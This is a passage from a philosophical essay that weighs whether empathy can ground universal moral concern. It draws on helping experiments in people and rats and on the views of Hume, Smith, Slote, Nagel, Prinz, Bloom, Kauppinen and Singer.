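In 1981 he and his colleagues asked 44 women to watch a student called Elaine receive electric shocks on what they believed was live television. Elaine was acting, and there were no shocks. After two of the ten rounds, Elaine seemed to be suffering badly, and the experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. Some women knew they could leave then even if they refused, while others expected to watch all ten rounds. Each woman had also read a questionnaire about values and interests that she thought Elaine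 had filled in. The researchers had made the answers either similar to the woman's own or different, because they expected similarity to increase concern. The table shows how many women offered to take the shocks.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed similar** | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| **Elaine seemed different** | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Women who thought Elaine was unlike them mostly offered to take her shocks only if they would otherwise have had to watch her receive them, which suggests they wanted to end their own discomfort. Most of those who thought she was like them offered even when they could have left.

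However, leaving would not have spared the women guilt. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) accepts that other experiments by Batson count against guilt alone, and against the expected satisfaction of helping alone, but objects that the two together might explain the results. He also cites studies in which empathy led people to help only when helping took little effort or sacrifice. Those findings are hard to reconcile with the women volunteering for electric shocks.

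The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that concern can cause helping. But how much concern the women felt seems to have depended on a few answers to a questionnaire.

### Whom rats and football supporters help

Rats are selective too. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, 2014) put white rats, one at a time, in an arena with another rat trapped in a tube whose door opened only from the outside. The trapped rat was either white or from a black-and-white strain. Each free rat had an hour a day for twelve days, and the researchers counted how many learnt to release the trapped one.

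| Free rat's companions | Trapped rat | Learnt to release it |
|---|---|---|
| **White cagemate** | The cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| **White cagemate** | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| **White cagemate** | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| **Black-and-white cagemate** | The cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| **Black-and-white cagemate, earlier** | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| **Black-and-white family from birth** | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
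| **Black-and-white family from birth** | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

Two weeks with one black-and-white rat led most white rats to help strangers of that strain. White rats raised in black-and-white families hardly ever helped other white rats, and the one exception had spent more time with white rats in infancy than the rest had. The groups are small, but *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats* reports a similar gap in a later experiment, where six of eight rats learned to free a cagemate and none of eight learned to free a stranger of the other strain.

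Some critics think rats free a trapped rat because they want company, not because its distress moves them. If so, the experiment shows whose company rats prefer. Trapped rats gave about as many alarm calls whether or not their strain was familiar to the free rat, so a difference in distress probably doesn't explain which rats got help.

Human beings show a similar bias. In 2010 Grit Hein and colleagues scanned the brains of football supporters while they watched fans of their own team and of a rival team receive painful shocks. According to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, a region that is active when people are in pain themselves responded more to a fellow supporter's pain than to a rival's. The greater this response, the more willing supporters were to take on some of that person's pain. A region associated with pleasure was more active when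 a rival suffered. That suggests enjoyment but doesn't prove it, because the same region is active in other states.

The rat study also bears on whether empathy is evolved or learned. Selection may well have given rats the tendency to help, but they seem to learn whom to help from the rats they live with. In the wild, those rats would mostly be relatives, so selection could favour this way of learning. The bias may take time to develop. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of such experiments, describes a study in which adolescent rats treated the two groups alike and adults did not.

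Neither learned nor evolved empathy has more authority than the other. Experience may make a rat that has lived with black-and-white rats better at reading their signals. But two white rats with different upbringings would free different strangers, even if both strangers were equally distressed. Experience can also teach hostility, as when parents raise children to despise the next village. Evolved empathy, in turn, is shaped by selection, which favours whatever response leaves more offspring. However empathy arose, we can find out whether it is accurate only by checking how the other animal is doing, and we need a standard of fairness before we can call it unfair.

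### Hume, Smith and Slote

Hume knew that sympathy was biased but still based his account of moral judgement on it. By sympathy he meant roughly what we call empathy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains how he thought it worked. In his example, seeing surgical instruments ready for someone else's operation makes you think of pain, faintly at first. But you are always vividly aware of yourself, and because the patient resembles you, some of this vividness passes to the thought of the pain until you feel it. Hume argued that we approve of a character trait when sympathy with the people it affects gives us pleasure, and disapprove when that sympathy makes us uneasy.

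This mechanism responds less to people who are far away or unlike us, yet we don't think honesty is a greater virtue in a neighbour than in a foreigner. Hume answered that we judge people from "some common point of view", by imagining how they affect those who deal with them and ignoring our own connection to them. We need to do this to talk to one another. If each monkey on the island called whoever fed it "good", they would use the word for different monkeys, and each would change its mind whenever it changed companions.

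Hume admitted that our feelings don't always follow these corrections, and that sometimes we correct only our language. People can sincerely call a distant famine terrible and feel very little about it. In *Hume's Theory of Moral Imagination*, Collier (2010) thinks Hume can explain this by distinguishing two kinds of sympathy. We mirror the emotions of people whose distress we perceive, and so feel compassion for them, but we understand the suffering of distant strangers more intellectually. If so, the correction can change what we believe about strangers without making us care much more about them.

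Another objection concerns whose feelings Hume's judge considers. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, argues that if we sympathise only with a person's own circle, we should admire a corrupt politician whose friends all prosper. He prefers Adam Smith's account in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), in which we judge our own conduct by imagining how a "fair and impartial spectator" would see it. This spectator considers people's motives as well as the effects of their actions, and asks whether any reasonable person would share the victim's resentment.

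Smith did not think fellow-feeling was strong enough to make us impartial. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has killed the whole population of China. The man makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified to let all those people die to save the finger. Smith attributes this to "reason, principle, conscience" rather than to the "feeble spark" of benevolence. He believed that conscience develops as we imagine how others see us, so sympathy helps to form it, but he did not think sympathy with the victims was enough to overcome self-love.

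The philosopher Michael Slote relies on empathy more directly. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he argues that an action is wrong if and only if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. He accepts that even fully developed empathy is stronger for people who are near, and thinks our obligations towards them are stronger too. For example, he holds that we have a stronger obligation not to kill civilians face to face than not to bomb them, because killing them face to face shows a greater lack of empathy.

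Kauppinen tests this with two murderers who both want to relieve their frustration. One is a soldier who shoots a family he knows to be harmless. The other kills a similar family by destroying their home with a drone, from an office thousands of miles away. The soldier may have to be more callous, but both families have the same right not to be killed. Slote's theory implies that the two killings are not equally wrong, because on his theory wrongness depends on a feature of the killer and not on what happens to the victims.

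Slote can point out that most people think parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. But his explanation also seems to justify favouring people of our own race, if we empathise with them more. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes an experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched a needle prick people's faces. One of the brain regions that usually respond to others' pain became more active only when the person pricked was from the participant's own group. Slote could say that fully developed empathy would not depend on race, but he would then need a standard for deciding which differences in empathy are faults.

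### From my pain to yours

An argument from sentience might supply this standard. It has four steps.

1. I know from within that my pain is bad.
2. Nothing about me makes my pain special.
3. Empathy lets me recognise the same badness in another's pain.
4. So another's pain is bad too, and I have a reason to relieve it.

This would be what the larger argument needs, because it applies to every creature that can feel, including lizards that have nothing to offer in return, and it gives even a planter who profits from his slaves a reason to act ethically.

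The first step seems the safest, since someone in agony hardly needs a theory to know that the pain is bad. But they may know only that it is bad for them. Suppose a woman wakes after an accident in great pain, with no idea who she is. She still thinks the pain is bad, so its badness apparently doesn't depend on her name, character or past. She seems to have learned something about pain in general, but she still knows that this pain is hers, and that may be the only thing that gives her a reason to end it.

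The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a version of that step in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He began with prudence. If I know that I will have toothache next week, I have a reason to see a dentist today, though nothing hurts yet. If I denied this, I would be treating the present as more real than other times. Nagel argued that someone who sees no reason to relieve other people's pain similarly treats himself as more real than other people.

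He also appealed to a familiar question, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If you are standing on my foot, I dislike it, and I also think you have a reason to move because it hurts. The same reason applies to me if I am standing on your foot.

An egoist can answer that each person has a reason to relieve their own pain but no one else's. This rule applies to everybody, so it doesn't treat the egoist as special. If you stand on his foot, he will want you to move and may threaten you, but he won't say that his pain alone gives you a reason to move.

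Nagel thought this egoist could not make the same judgement about himself impersonally as he makes in the first person. When the egoist thinks "I have a reason to end this pain", the thought moves him to act. When he describes himself impersonally, as one man among many who has a reason to end his own pain, the judgement doesn't move him in the same way. The egoist can reply that it moves him as soon as he adds that he is that man. Similarly, everyone who reads a map showing a fire on a certain street learns the same fact, but only readers who know they are on that street have to run.

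The comparison with prudence has a weakness too. If I see the dentist today, I will be the one who benefits next week, whereas relieving your toothache benefits you. Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons must be shared by everyone. But in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he still held that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, because it seems just as dreadful when we set aside whose it is.

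The egoist is therefore consistent, but he has to say that the most important fact about a pain is whose it is, without pointing to any difference in how the pain feels. Many people will find Nagel's view more plausible for that reason. If they are right, they reached his view by thinking about what a reason is, which they could have done without sharing anyone's pain.

Empathy plays a part in the third step, but it isn't essential even there. Prinz points out that people can tell us we have hurt them, and that we know bats use sonar without being able to imagine what it is like. Empathy can also mislead, as it did when learning agents judged how much others valued apples by their own tastes. It is of little use with a lizard, whose face barely changes when it is hurt. Experiments on what injured animals choose provide better evidence. Lame chickens, for instance, eat more of a feed that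 contains a painkiller than healthy chickens do.

Empathy can still show people how bad a certain kind of suffering is when a report would not, but a skilled torturer can understand this equally well. That understanding becomes a reason to relieve the suffering only with the second step.

The same point counts against the idea that empathy justifies moral requirements. Prinz argues that a harmful action is wrong because of the harm, not because of the feelings of whoever judges it. The boy should stop pulling his sister's hair because it hurts her, even if he feels nothing.

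### The case against empathy

If harm is what matters, empathy may be a poor way to measure it. In *Against Empathy* (2016), Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everybody else in the dark. Empathy is therefore insensitive to numbers as well as biased. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so learning how many others needed help seems to have made people less generous.

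Empathy can also make people unfair. In 1995 Batson and colleagues told students about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. The students could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. About a third of the students asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

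Prinz adds that morality could do without empathy. People condemn tax evasion without picturing any victim, and they are angry when someone robs them, though it makes little sense to say that they empathise with themselves. Children can learn that hitting is wrong by being punished for it and imitating adults' anger. Psychopathy is the usual evidence that morality requires empathy, but people with psychopathy also feel unusually little fear and sadness. Prinz thinks this is a better explanation than their lack of empathy for why they fail to learn moral rules.

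Kauppinen replies that people first form rules by empathising with those affected in simple cases, then apply the rules to cases where they can't picture anyone affected. Someone who condemns tax evasion may be applying a rule against cheating that they formed this way. He also argues that if we learn morality only by absorbing the rules around us, it is hard to explain how people come to reject those rules, as some children of slaveholders did. He accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

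Another reply is that the critics should consider compassion or concern for others instead of empathy. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reason, and Prinz thinks that concern avoids many of empathy's faults. If a drug addict is delighted with her next dose, empathy would make us share her delight, while concern would make us worry about her. In experiments by Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues, training in empathy made participants feel worse when they watched films of people suffering, and later training in compassion reversed this.

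This distinction is compatible with the larger argument, which requires agents to care about others, not to share their feelings. But it doesn't remove the bias. The students who imagined how Sheri felt reported more compassion for her, and they moved her ahead of children in greater need. The women who took Elaine's place also seem to have acted from concern. Compassion is a better motive than shared distress, but it still favours whoever has our attention.

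Peterson (2017) defends empathy as a virtue with an important but complicated role in moral life. This fits the evidence well if empathy, like other virtues, needs good judgement to guide it. Empathy can lead someone to push a friend's child to the front of the queue, just as courage can help a burglar, and a person with the virtue would know when to resist that impulse.

### Where the correction comes from

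Almost everyone in this debate thinks empathy needs correction. If the standard for correcting it could come from empathy, a caring disposition might still be the whole of morality.

Hume compared correcting our sympathies with correcting our eyesight. A distant tower looks small, but we know that it would look large up close. Similarly, if we visited the victims of a distant famine, their hunger might move us as much as a neighbour's would. Empathy at close range can therefore correct a mistaken impression of how much distant people suffer, but it can't show that we should give their suffering equal weight. A mother may know that toothache hurts a stranger's child as much as it hurts her own, and still think that her own child comes first.

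Kauppinen derives the standard from the need to avoid conflict. Suppose a beggar politely asks a rich man for a coin and the rich man refuses. If you empathise with the beggar, you resent the refusal, but if you empathise with the rich man, who says he has worked hard for his money, you may resent the request. You could end the discomfort of these conflicting reactions by siding with whichever man is your friend. But if everyone did that, quarrels would get worse, so people are under pressure to adopt a view that both sides could share.

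People do seem able to adjust their feelings in this way. Kauppinen describes an experiment in which Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israelis a presentation likely to make them angry with Palestinians. Participants who had been asked to respond like scientists, coldly and with detachment, reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies. In a follow-up on a real political dispute, a similar effect was still present five months later. But the researchers had asked these participants to be detached, not to empathise with both sides, so the result fits Prinz's advice to rely less on empathy at least as well as it fits Kauppinen's theory.

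The need to avoid conflict is also a weak basis for universal care. It puts pressure on us to consider those who can quarrel with us, but not animals such as lizards, which can't. Kauppinen's impartial spectator would take the side of everyone affected, but a monkey that only wants to avoid conflict has no reason to go that far.

Kauppinen also draws on Hume's suggestion that our moral sense gains authority if we approve of it, by its own standards, when we reflect on where it came from. People tend to lose confidence in a moral belief when they discover that it came from favouritism, but may be pleased to learn that it came from impartial sympathy. Biased empathy fails this test for anyone who considers how the bias affects those left out, but that person is already being impartial. Someone who consults only their feelings for their own side would find nothing wrong with those feelings.

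Singer looks for the standard in reason. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argues that concern for others began with relatives and partners, but that creatures who can talk have to defend their conduct to their group. "It's good for me" won't persuade the others, so they look for reasons any member could accept. Once they see themselves as one person among many, they can see that their group is also one among many, and that belonging to a different group or species doesn't justify ignoring a creature's pain either. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may go further than they intended.

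Someone can follow this reasoning part of the way and then stop. All troops could follow the rule "Every troop should put its own members first", just as all people could follow the egoist's rule. Singer can ask what justifies it. If the answer is that troops know their own members' needs best, the rule depends on the idea that everyone's needs matter equally, and it doesn't allow a troop to ignore outsiders whom it could easily help. If the answer is that only one's own troop matters, Singer can call that limit arbitrary, but a person can accept it without contradicting himself.

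If Singer is right, the principle that extends care to every sentient creature comes from reasoning about care, and a creature could be deeply caring without ever reaching it. That creature would not have the whole of morality, which the fifth premise requires. But people who accept the principle may still need empathy to act on it. In 1789 British abolitionists distributed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed hundreds of captives lying side by side on its decks. Readers who already believed that all people mattered could see from it what the voyage was like, but those who thought that only their own countrymen mattered needed an argument as well.
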